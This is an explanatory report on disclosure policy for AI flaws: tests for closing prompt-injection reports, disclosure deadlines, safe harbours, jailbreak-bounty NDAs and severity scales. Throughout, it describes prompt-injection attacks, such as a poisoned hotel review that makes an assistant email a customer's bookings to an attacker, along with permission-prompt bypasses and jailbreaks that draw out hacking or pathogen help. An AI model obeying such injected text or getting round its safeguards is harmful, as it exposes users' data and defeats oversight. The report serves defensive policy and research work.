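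Accepting a risk can be reasonable if the vendor explains it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting that lets it edit files without asking each time, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic doesn't count this as a vulnerability because it holds the user who chose the setting responsible for the consequences. The company may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation.

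Sometimes one broad fix covers many reports. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on such a fix for ways to bypass the prompt in which Claude Code asks permission to run a command. It warned finders that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. That saves work, but these reports, like other apparent duplicates, should stay open until someone has tested them against the finished fix.

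### A measurable test for closing a report

A vendor can judge a fix to a model more reliably if it decides beforehand what would count as success. For the hotel-review attack, the test could work like this:

1. Staff write several hundred variations of the finder's text, with different wording, languages and positions in the review.
2. They give some of these to the people developing the remedy and hold the rest back.
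3. After the change, they run the held-back variations, each in a new conversation.
4. They close the report if the success rate is below a level set in advance and the assistant still answers ordinary questions about hotels.

Holding some variations back matters because a filter can learn to recognise the examples its developers saw and miss everything else.

The number of attempts needed depends on the level. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. An attack with a true rate of 1% would fail 299 times in a row just under 5% of the time (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495), so 299 held-back attempts without a success are enough. If the company wants to allow for one success, it needs 473 attempts. It has to choose the number before it starts, because the 95% confidence would no longer hold if it added attempts until the result looked good.

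A 1% success rate may still be too high, because if 1,000 customers ask the assistant about a hotel with a poisoned review, about ten of them will be victims. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Software can make those attempts overnight, but it is often easier to make a successful attack harmless. If the assistant can't send an email until the customer presses a button, staff can check that rule by reading the code instead of relying on statistics.

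The calculation also covers only attacks similar to those in the test, and a determined attacker will write new ones. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for critical flaws in widely used software, in which testers use advanced models to look for ways around a new patch. An AI vendor could test a filter the same way before closing the report. It should also repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes, and reopen the report if the attack works again.

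None of this protects people who run a released model themselves. The developer can't recall the weights, because a downloaded file works without connecting to the developer's servers. Larch AI could publish corrected weights and urge people to switch, but an attacker who wants the old behaviour will keep the old file. The developer can close a report about released weights once it has published a new version and a warning, but should state that the flaw remains in existing copies.

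### How quickly vendors respond in practice

Piao and colleagues found a response commitment in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of the others. That is about 68 policies, so only around a quarter of the 264 AI vendors in the study promised anything about timing. The difference probably has little to do with AI itself, because policies that mention AI were also more likely to include every other element the researchers counted, except a contact, which all the policies had. The promises ranged from "within 90 days" to a reply as soon as possible, which commits the vendor to very little.

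Piao and colleagues report that, before the Eurostar and xAI cases, Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single invisible change to a text could disrupt their commercial language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies made no fix at the time. ClawdBytes (2026) relays one researcher's claim to have received no reply in 94 days from Anthropic's address for model safety reports, but this is weak evidence because it is an unsigned retelling of one side's account.

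Such cases can't show what is typical, because people rarely write about reports that a vendor handled well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks. No comparable statistics seem to exist yet.

The best figures on speed are for open-source maintainers who receive reports of flaws that Anthropic's models find in their code. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

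| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports, so they were reading most of them but had not yet fixed the flaws. The number patched is somewhat too low because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. Some reports are also recent, and some that Anthropic sent without outside checks may be wrong, but these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of seven to one.

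In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update gave an average of two weeks to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. This average can include only flaws that already have a patch, and at the time maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The true average must be longer because the slow cases were still open.

### AI-driven discovery and the 90-day window

Project Zero made 90 days the usual disclosure deadline, which suited a time when an expert needed weeks to find a serious flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's argument that the assumptions behind that deadline no longer hold, including the assumption that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it.

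Some direct evidence counts against that assumption. In 2026 the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported the same flaw and a second one, according to Zorz. Anthropic reports that different finders are discovering the same flaws more often, though it gives no figures.

Attackers have also become faster at exploiting a flaw after its fix comes out. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and AI does much of that work. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an attack. In its June 2026 guidance, *Frontier AI*, NCSC New Zealand likewise tells defenders that they have less time to patch and should assume that attackers will get in.

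Project Zero's first response, in July 2025, was a small change. It kept its 90-day disclosure deadline but began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it had made a report (Willis, 2025). Project Zero and Anthropic made larger changes in November 2026, on the 13th and 16th respectively. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the company's old and new timelines.

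| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero: publication | 90 days to fix, plus 30 for users to install the fix | 90 days in all; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic: publication | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest |
| Anthropic: referral to a coordinator if the maintainer doesn't answer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Anthropic: wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

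Anthropic's changes apply to reports from 1 January 2027. They exclude findings that no human has reviewed, and the company will negotiate when a flaw is in critical infrastructure or requires a change to a technical standard. It had not strictly enforced its old limit. When some serious flaws were still unpublished after more than 90 days, it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether severe flaws should have a shorter deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but the harm is a good reason to fix the worst flaws first. A single deadline has little downside for Project Zero because it reports only substantial flaws. A vendor that receives all kinds of reports needs to rank them, so Anthropic's approach is the better model for a vendor's policy.

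The main objection to shorter windows is that AI has sped up reporting more than repair. Greg (2026) argued on a mailing list hosted by Openwall that language models produce code that is both correct and secure only about half the time. He concluded that any change to embargoes should take this imbalance into account, since ending an embargo early interrupts the people working on a fix without producing one. Anthropic's figures also show the imbalance, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

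Whether a shorter deadline helps depends on how much sooner it leads the vendor to fix the flaw. Suppose there is a 30% chance each month that an attacker independently finds the flaw. Over 90 days, the chance is about 66% (1 − 0.7^3). If a 30-day deadline leads the vendor to fix the flaw in 30 days, the chance of discovery before the fix falls to 30%. If the fix still takes 90 days, publication on day 30 lets every attacker learn of the flaw 60 days before it is fixed. If the monthly chance is 5%, the chance over 90 days is only about 14%, and early publication is much harder to justify. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the real rate, which probably varies widely between programs.

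Project Zero's gradual schedule is a sensible response to this uncertainty because it gives vendors more than a year to become faster before the limit reaches 30 days. Anthropic's change is more abrupt. The suggested patches and 14-day extension it offers will help, but the PHP response took OpenAI and its partners two months, even with government involvement. Zorz reports that OpenAI is still asking maintainers how long disclosure windows should be. Under OpenAI's plan, responders reconsider the disclosure date if attackers exploit the flaw, details leak, a public patch reveals the flaw, or work on the fix stalls.

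These changes were designed for ordinary software, and only some of the reasoning behind them applies to AI systems. A hosted assistant has no public patch for attackers to study or for users to delay installing. Once the travel company has fixed its own server, it gains little by delaying publication for another 30 days. A prompt that gets past a safeguard may also be easier to rediscover than a flaw deep in a program, since anyone with an account can try variations.

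A 30-day limit fits worst when the fix requires retraining. The closest comparison is Anthropic's exception for flaws that require a new technical standard, where the finder and vendor agree on a longer period. The vendor should still have to limit the danger within the normal period by adding a filter or reducing permissions. For released weights, an embargo gives operators time to add their own protections, but extending it can't fix existing copies. After a fixed period, such as 90 days, the finder could announce that the weakness exists and explain how to guard against it, but withhold a working method of exploiting it if that would help someone build a weapon.

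An AI vendor can set a 90-day wait in its own policy, but it can't hold finders to that wait if they haven't agreed to it. From January 2027, if its product includes ordinary software that these organisations examine, the vendor should be ready to act within 30 days.

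## Legal protection and confidentiality for finders

A finder who follows a vendor's timetable exactly can still receive a legal threat or lose the account they used for testing. Vendors can remove much of this risk by offering a safe harbour against lawsuits and penalties, but most safe harbours suit websites better than AI models. Developers that pay for jailbreaks also ask finders to keep them confidential, sometimes indefinitely.

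### What a finder risks

A finder who alters a booking number might get a travel company's assistant to show them a stranger's itinerary. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act both punish unauthorised access to a computer, even when the finder means well. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* calls many such laws "outdated and overly broad". In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges under the American act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), though companies can still sue.

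The stranger's itinerary is also personal data. The NCSC template lets finders keep such data for as long as they need it, up to a month after the fix, but Anthropic tells them not to retain any. Anthropic's rule is awkward to follow with a chatbot, because the itinerary stays in the finder's chat history and that conversation is the best evidence of the flaw. A vendor should tell finders when it has saved the conversation from its own logs, so that they can delete their copy.

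Some outputs other than child sexual abuse material are also risky to possess. In Britain, it is an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A finder who saves a model's bomb-making instructions as proof would have to rely on the reasonable excuse defence.

### Breaking the rules without breaking in

People who test a model's safeguards usually type questions into their own accounts, without bypassing a password or seeing anyone else's data. But developers' usage policies forbid users to seek harmful outputs, and researchers can only find out whether a model will refuse a harmful request by making it. VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies whose terms, though meant to deter malicious users, often prohibited such research in 2024.

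If a researcher breaches a vendor's terms, the vendor can close the account, sue for breach of contract, or argue that the breach made the access unauthorised. Lawsuits against good-faith testers of AI seem to be rare, but ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* reports that OpenAI characterised the New York Times's testing of ChatGPT as "hacking". The testing consisted of ordinary prompting. The Times was already suing OpenAI over copyright, so OpenAI was arguing as a litigant, not responding to a vulnerability report, but the accusation still gives researchers reason to worry.

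Account suspension is the more common complaint. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* states that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Nobody seems to have counted the suspensions. Developers can approve researchers in advance, but AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* describes some of these programmes as unresponsive. Researchers who get no reply have to keep waiting or risk losing their accounts by testing without approval.

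The Justice Department's policy concerns research into security flaws, so it is less help to someone testing an AI system for bias, such as whether a hiring chatbot favours men. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

### The 2024 proposal and what followed

*Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation*, published by Longpre and 22 co-authors in March 2024, asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith, public-interest research from lawsuits if the researchers followed established disclosure practices. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from termination. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, both would cover research into any flaw, including outputs that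 a company's terms prohibit. Longpre and the co-authors considered researcher access programmes an inadequate substitute because the programmes were underfunded, represented too few communities and depended on the companies.

An attacker who is caught could claim to be a researcher. A vendor can usually tell the difference from whether the person reported the problem, how soon they reported it, and what they did with the output in the meantime. Someone could still collect dangerous instructions and send a report as cover, so the protection should extend only to as much harmful output as the finder needs to demonstrate the problem.

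More than 350 people signed an open letter in support, and the Federation of American Scientists called on Congress to act, but the law has changed little. Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office to exempt AI research from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. The office refused, partly because it thought the section doesn't apply to some common testing techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that this interpretation gives researchers an argument if someone threatens to sue them, but that other techniques may still be legally risky.

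On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) released a standard safe harbour for AI research, alongside the one it had offered for ordinary security research since 2022. Companies that run programmes on its platform can adopt either or both. The ordinary one is on by default in new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI one. Opting in doesn't add any systems to the programme's scope.

Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy, which HackerOne hosts, lists neither standard safe harbour, so the company apparently relies on its own clause.

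### A safe harbour clause, part by part

A vendor that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* first declares good-faith AI research to be "authorized activity". This is probably the statement's most valuable part, because computer misuse offences depend on the access being unauthorised. Anthropic promises not to take legal action but doesn't expressly authorise the research, so its finders depend more on the company's restraint. HackerOne suggests that authorisation could also help the vendor show that a finder's access wasn't a reportable data breach under some privacy laws.

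The vendor promises not to sue or report the finder, even if the finder bypassed technical protections. This resolves the section 1201 problem for the vendor's own claims. Anthropic's promise is "subject to Anthropic's compliance with applicable laws and legal obligations". This condition has a legitimate use, though it looks like a loophole. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they learn of, so a vendor couldn't keep an unconditional promise never to report anyone.

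The vendor also exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any conflicting restriction in its terms of service or acceptable use policy. This matters more for AI than for a website, because breaking those terms may be the finder's only violation. GitHub offers a similar limited exemption. Anthropic's clause has no such exemption, so someone who emails the company a jailbreak, as its policy invites them to, may have broken its usage rules without any clear protection.

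HackerOne's text doesn't mention account bans. A finder could argue that a vendor can't ban people for breaking terms it has waived, but an automated system may close the account before anyone reads the report. The technical safe harbour proposed in 2024 was meant to protect finders from such bans.

Anthropic already uses some methods that help staff tell whose requests they are looking at. In its security bounty, finders must open accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne username to each request. In its biology bounty, accepted participants get free access to a version of the model reserved for authorised testing. An attacker could copy a username, so a vendor shouldn't switch off its monitoring for tagged requests, but it can have a person check the claim before closing the account. People who find a flaw by chance have no tag, so they need a quick way to appeal an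 account closure and a reporting form that works without logging in.

Good faith is the main condition for legal protection. HackerOne defines good-faith AI research as testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve safety or security. Its definition for ordinary software covers access "solely" for such testing, but the AI definition omits that word, which helps journalists and academics who also want to write about the results. Demanding payment for findings, taking sensitive data unnecessarily or copying a system to build a competitor may count as bad faith.

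Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether a finder acted in good faith. HackerOne argues that neither side should decide this alone and that a vendor shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards. That seems right, because finders have little assurance before testing if their protection depends on the vendor's later opinion of their motives. But HackerOne only tells parties who disagree to look to best practices and standards, and doesn't say who should settle the dispute.

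Two of Anthropic's other conditions are harder to defend. Finders must comply with all applicable laws, which is circular if the law forbids unauthorised access and the policy authorises nothing. Finders also must not live in a country under US sanctions. Sanctions may prevent Anthropic from paying a finder in Iran, but that finder's report could be just as useful, and the company would give up little by promising not to sue.

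HackerOne's text protects research "reported to us while this program is active", so it does not cover a finder who tests a model for a week and finds nothing to report. A better clause would protect everyone who tests within the rules and require a report only from those who find a problem.

A vendor can't bind other companies, so the travel company can't promise that Larch AI won't sue. GitHub passes non-identifying details of a report to an affected third party only after that party commits not to take legal action against the finder, and it shares names only with the finder's written permission. The travel company could do the same when it forwards a report to Larch AI. Under HackerOne's text, if someone else brings a case against the finder, the vendor will make it known, at the finder's request, that the research was in good faith. Prosecutors can take this into account, but they don't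 need the vendor's agreement to bring charges. A vendor also can't make it lawful to possess material that the law forbids.

### The toolkit's legal clause

The NCSC's template policy has a short legal clause instead of a safe harbour. A safe harbour can make access lawful by authorising it, but this clause does not permit anything unlawful and leaves the finder's legal position largely unchanged. The template forbids access to "excessive" data, so a finder might argue that the organisation had agreed to some access, though probably only after someone had already complained about them.

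The clause also does not give permission for anything that might put "partner organisations" in breach of their legal obligations. A finder can't know what those obligations are. For a chatbot operator, the partner could be the model's developer, whose contract might require the operator to prevent the prompts a finder would try.

| Part | HackerOne's AI text | Anthropic's policy | NCSC template |
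|---|---|---|---|
| Authorises research | Yes | Not expressly | No |
| Promises no legal action | Yes | Yes, subject to its legal obligations | No |
| Waives conflicting terms | Yes, to a limited extent | No | No |
| Protects accounts | Not expressly | No | No |
| Covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards | Yes, on systems in scope | No | Unclear |
| Decides who acted in good faith | Both sides should try to agree | Anthropic | Not addressed |
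| Helps if someone else sues | Yes, on request | No | No |

The British government has gone slightly further on one of its own sites. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *Vulnerability Reporting Service* uses nearly the same policy but adds that, if a third party takes legal action against a finder who complied with the policy, it "can take steps" to make that compliance known. This wording doesn't promise that it will do so, but it is still better for finders than no statement.

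A British public body can offer more than this, since HackerOne lists the Ministry of Defence among the organisations that provide a safe harbour. In February 2026, HackerOne (2026) asked the government to promote such protection for AI security research. HackerOne sells disclosure programmes, so it benefits when they spread, but the NCSC also endorsed sample safe harbour wording in the joint guidance of July 2026. An organisation that uses the toolkit should replace the template's legal clause with similar safe harbour wording.

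### How many vendors offer a safe harbour

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI vulnerabilities (about 32 of 48) and 18% of those that don't (about 22 of 120). They describe the first group as "more than twice as likely" to have one, but on these figures it is nearly four times as likely. In total, only about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five, offered a safe harbour. The researchers identified these promises mainly by their headings, so they may have missed a few within other text.

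Among the policies that don't mention AI, 36% have a section on obeying the law, twice the share that offer finders legal protection. Three quarters of those sections don't name a particular law, so finders must work out which laws apply.

The 67% figure can easily give too favourable an impression, because a policy may mention AI only to exclude it. Anthropic's disclosure policy contains a safe harbour but excludes adversarial testing of the company's models. The study doesn't count how many safe harbours cover attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, the figure a jailbreak finder most needs.

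### Non-disclosure agreements in jailbreak bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay selected researchers for universal jailbreaks that draw out dangerous biological information, and both require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", the test questions, details of the safeguards, or who else takes part. Anthropic may share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

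Under the terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI has since moved the programme to GPT-5.6 and accepts applications on a rolling basis. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* still requires accepted applicants to sign an agreement.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a programme for reporting jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement.

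| Term | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology (GPT-5.5) | Anthropic, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Accepted applicants | Invited or accepted researchers | Anyone |
| Pays for findings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing a finding | Only with consent, even after a fix | Covered by the agreement | Allowed once the finder has coordinated the timing |
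| Telling another affected vendor | Apparently only with consent | Unclear | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, since the company opened the second after the US government had restricted Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. The type of harm could also contribute. Defenders can patch software that a jailbroken model has learned to attack, but nobody can take back a recipe for a pathogen. That would justify tighter control of biological prompts and answers, but not hiding the fact that someone had found a jailbreak.

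### The case for silence

Attackers may need to do little more than copy a published jailbreak, so Anthropic's draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks gives a technique that is already public the full score for how easily attackers can obtain it. A technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating.

After a jailbreak is fixed, the same method may still work on an older model, a competitor's model or downloaded weights. This is the best argument for Anthropic's rule on resolved jailbreaks. The test questions and details of the safeguards also need protection, since anyone who had them could prepare a better attack. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media isn't safe.

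Paying finders to keep their findings confidential may also be better than having no programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's argument that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### The case against indefinite silence

The risk that attackers will use a jailbreak method is a reason to keep it from the public, but not from another developer whose model has the same weakness. Suppose a researcher has joined both Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology programmes and finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Anthropic's terms seem to require its consent before the researcher tells OpenAI, and OpenAI's agreement may prevent the researcher from telling Anthropic. For ordinary flaws in its websites, however, Anthropic promises that it will "never attempt to restrict" reports to other companies.

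Developers can share jailbreaks with each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The public can't tell how much the members use it, and a developer outside the forum may not receive any of the information.

Governments may also need to know about a jailbreak before the model's developer chooses to tell them. The Fable 5 case offers some evidence for both sides. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's safeguards. The US government learned of their report and applied export controls on 12 June 2026. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July.

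Government attention probably made the fix come sooner. But the jailbreak kept Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks, although Anthropic considered it minor and its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, though US government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong. The case is a better argument for telling governments how serious a jailbreak is than for telling them nothing. Anthropic has since promised to notify the US government of "significant" jailbreaks, but it will presumably decide which ones qualify.

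The agreements also cover too much. They still bind the researcher when a developer rejects a submission as too minor to reward, even though the developer then has less reason to keep the finding secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a developer may want secrecy because it fears creating a record that could later help someone prove negligence in court.

Non-disclosure agreements bind only the people who sign them, and some capable testers won't sign one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who called signing "a lot to ask", and note that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. A few online comments can't show how many people stay away. Researchers who refuse to sign can still report universal biological jailbreaks to Anthropic through a form on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. Anthropic makes the agreement a condition of joining its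 bounty, so people who only use the form shouldn't have to sign it.

### Terms in between

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep confidentiality agreements but narrow them. Researchers would not disclose harmful outputs or full prompts, but could describe their work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or an agreed period has passed. They could also notify governments and any other developer whose models have the same weakness.

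Anthropic has already loosened other confidentiality rules in this way. In May 2026, according to Quartz (2026), it began letting partners in Project Glasswing share software flaws found using its Mythos model with regulators, industry bodies and the public, under responsible-disclosure norms. When Anthropic itself finds flaws in other vendors' software, it sets a deadline of 30 or 45 days, so it doesn't generally require indefinite confidentiality.

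If a confidentiality agreement lets researchers describe a jailbreak in "general terms", it has to define that phrase, because a single sentence may be enough for someone to rebuild the jailbreak. Researchers could safely disclose the affected models, the kind of harm, the dates and whether the fix worked, as long as they leave out the method. The agreement also needs an end date, since a developer might never declare its fix complete.

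A company could cover both legal protection and confidentiality with wording like this:

> We authorise good-faith research on [systems in scope] that follows this policy, including attempts to bypass our models' safeguards, whether or not you find a problem. We will not sue you for this research, or report you to the authorities unless the law requires it. If our terms of service or usage policy conflict with this policy, this policy applies. We will not permanently close your account because of this research. If our systems suspend it, you can write to [address], and a member of our team will review the suspension within 5 working days. If we disagree about whether you acted in good faith, we will ask [independent person or organisation] to decide. We cannot give permission on behalf of other companies, or make it lawful to keep illegal material. If someone else takes legal action against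 you, we will confirm on request that you followed this policy. You do not have to sign anything to send us a report. We ask you to keep working prompts and harmful answers confidential. You may contact a coordinator, a responsible government body or another vendor whose system has the same weakness at any time, and may share the method with them securely if they need it. Once we fix the problem or [agreed period] passes, whichever comes first, you may publish which systems it affected, what harm it could have caused, when you reported it and how we responded.

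The travel company should check its contract with Larch AI before using the first paragraph. If the contract forbids attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, the company needs Larch AI's written consent before it invites anyone to try.

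## Rating severity, coordinating vendors and publishing advisories

The travel company may not deal with Larch AI directly. Many operators rent a model through a cloud provider, which runs it on its own servers. Suppose the booking assistant uses Larch AI's model through a provider named Fenwick Cloud, and a customer reports that the assistant showed them a stranger's itinerary. At least three faults could cause this, and a different company would need to fix each one.

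| Possible fault | Who can repair it | What the travel company can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can query every customer's bookings | Travel company | Restrict the query, which is also the repair |
| Fenwick's servers mix up two conversations | Fenwick Cloud | Switch off the assistant |
| Larch AI trained the model on old transcripts, and it repeats one | Larch AI | Filter booking details out of answers |

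Servers sometimes mix up conversations. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats because of a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI used. OpenAI acted as a vendor when it repaired its own service for its users, and as a finder when it sent a patch to the library's maintainers.

### Passing a report upstream

Clause 8 of the standard covers this double role. In the contents list of ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), the part on vendors with multiple roles has one heading for reporting among vendors and another for giving them vulnerability information. For the stranger's itinerary, the travel company could apply it like this:

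1. It acknowledges the customer's report and cuts the assistant off from the bookings database.
2. Staff repeat the test with parts of the system removed. If the itinerary still appears when they put the question straight to the model through Fenwick, the fault is probably not in the app. If it also appears on a copy of the model that Fenwick doesn't host, the fault is probably in the model.
3. The company now becomes a finder. It reports to Fenwick and Larch AI with the model version, the times, the session identifiers and the date of the customer's report. It redacts the itinerary, and leaves out the customer's name unless they agree to share it.
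4. Larch AI works out who else is at risk. Fenwick may be the only one that knows which of its customers use the model, so it has to pass on any warning.
5. The answer returns by the same route, and the travel company tells the customer.

If the travel company has a contract only with Fenwick, it depends on Larch AI's public disclosure policy, as any other outsider does. A company that builds on someone else's model should therefore read the supplier's policy before signing. The travel company should also ask Fenwick for a named security contact.

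### What a CVSS score measures

Fenwick and Larch AI will both want to know how serious the reported flaw is. Vendors usually rate this with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an American non-profit, owns CVSS. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

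The latest version, 4.0, takes its scores from a table of expert rankings. Version 3.1, which many advisories still used in 2025, has a formula that is easier to follow. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, it is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score is zero if the impact is zero. Otherwise, it is the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

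The hidden instructions in the hotel review make the assistant email a customer's bookings to an attacker. The attack works over the internet (0.85) and needs no special conditions (0.77) or privileges (0.85). The customer has to ask about the hotel, and if that counts as user interaction (0.62), exploitability is 2.84. A high loss of confidentiality (0.56) gives an impact of 3.60. The sum is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5, a medium score.

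But a rater could argue that an ordinary question isn't an interaction, because the customer does nothing unusual. The factor then becomes 0.85 and the score 7.5, which is high. Microsoft took this view in June 2025 when it scored a similar flaw in its Copilot assistant. The formula also has no good way to account for the attack working only six times in ten. Still, Fenwick's staff can learn roughly what they need to know from either score, which is that a stranger can read private data with little effort.

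The CVSS formula doesn't work for jailbreaks. If a user gets detailed help with a pathogen in their own session, no private information has leaked, nobody has altered any data and the service still works. The impact is zero, so the score is 0.0. A rater could call the bypass a low loss of integrity (0.22), which gives 4.3 for a user with an ordinary account, but a jailbreak that makes the model swear would get the same score. Intigriti also calls CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings but not for AI safety.

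Even some people who use CVSS for ordinary software criticize it. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, points out that the score ignores whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. CISA has since stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision method that takes such circumstances into account. These circumstances matter a great deal for AI, because a jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live servers.

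### Two scales made for AI

Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI systems so that its engineers and outside finders could discuss reports in the same terms. It has four levels: critical, important, moderate and low. These are some of the ratings it gives:

| Flaw | Rating |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection sends out another user's data without a click | Critical |
| The same, but the victim has to click something | Important |
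| Prompt injection changes only what the model writes | Content issue, no rating |
| Poisoned training data in a model whose output reaches other users | Critical |
| The same, but only the attacker sees the output | Low |
| A working copy of a confidential model | Critical |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Not in scope |

Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. On this scale the hotel-review injection is critical, because the assistant sends the email by itself. If the customer must press a button before any email goes out, the rating drops to important. A jailbreak in the attacker's own session is a content issue, so it gets no rating.

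Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, from the summer of 2026, covers what Microsoft's scale leaves out, but only for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anthropic developed it with partners that include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the output takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks the technique works on
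- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and prompting skill an attack needs once someone knows the technique
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times worse than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, raters may raise the level, for example because no fix is likely soon or because the jailbreak does more harm when combined with another one, but they may not lower it.

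Anthropic's worked example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a very widely used logging library. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, so the capability gain is large. The jailbreak would score zero for breadth if it found only that flaw, but a rater could raise the final level because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is serious in itself. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same answer would have no capability gain and be rated CJS-0.

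This moving baseline is sensible, but it could give the most widespread jailbreaks the lowest severity rating. If a jailbreak works on every leading model, each developer could say that its own model adds nothing because attackers can already get the same help from its competitors. The framework should make clear that the comparison is with other models whose safeguards are working.

The table rates three findings on the different scales.

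| Finding | CVSS 3.1 | Microsoft | CJS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel review makes the assistant email out a customer's bookings | 6.5 or 7.5 | Critical | Not covered |
| A jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today | 0.0 | Content issue | CJS-0 |
| A jailbroken model gives detailed help with a pathogen | 0.0, or 4.3 as a loss of integrity | Content issue | Not covered |

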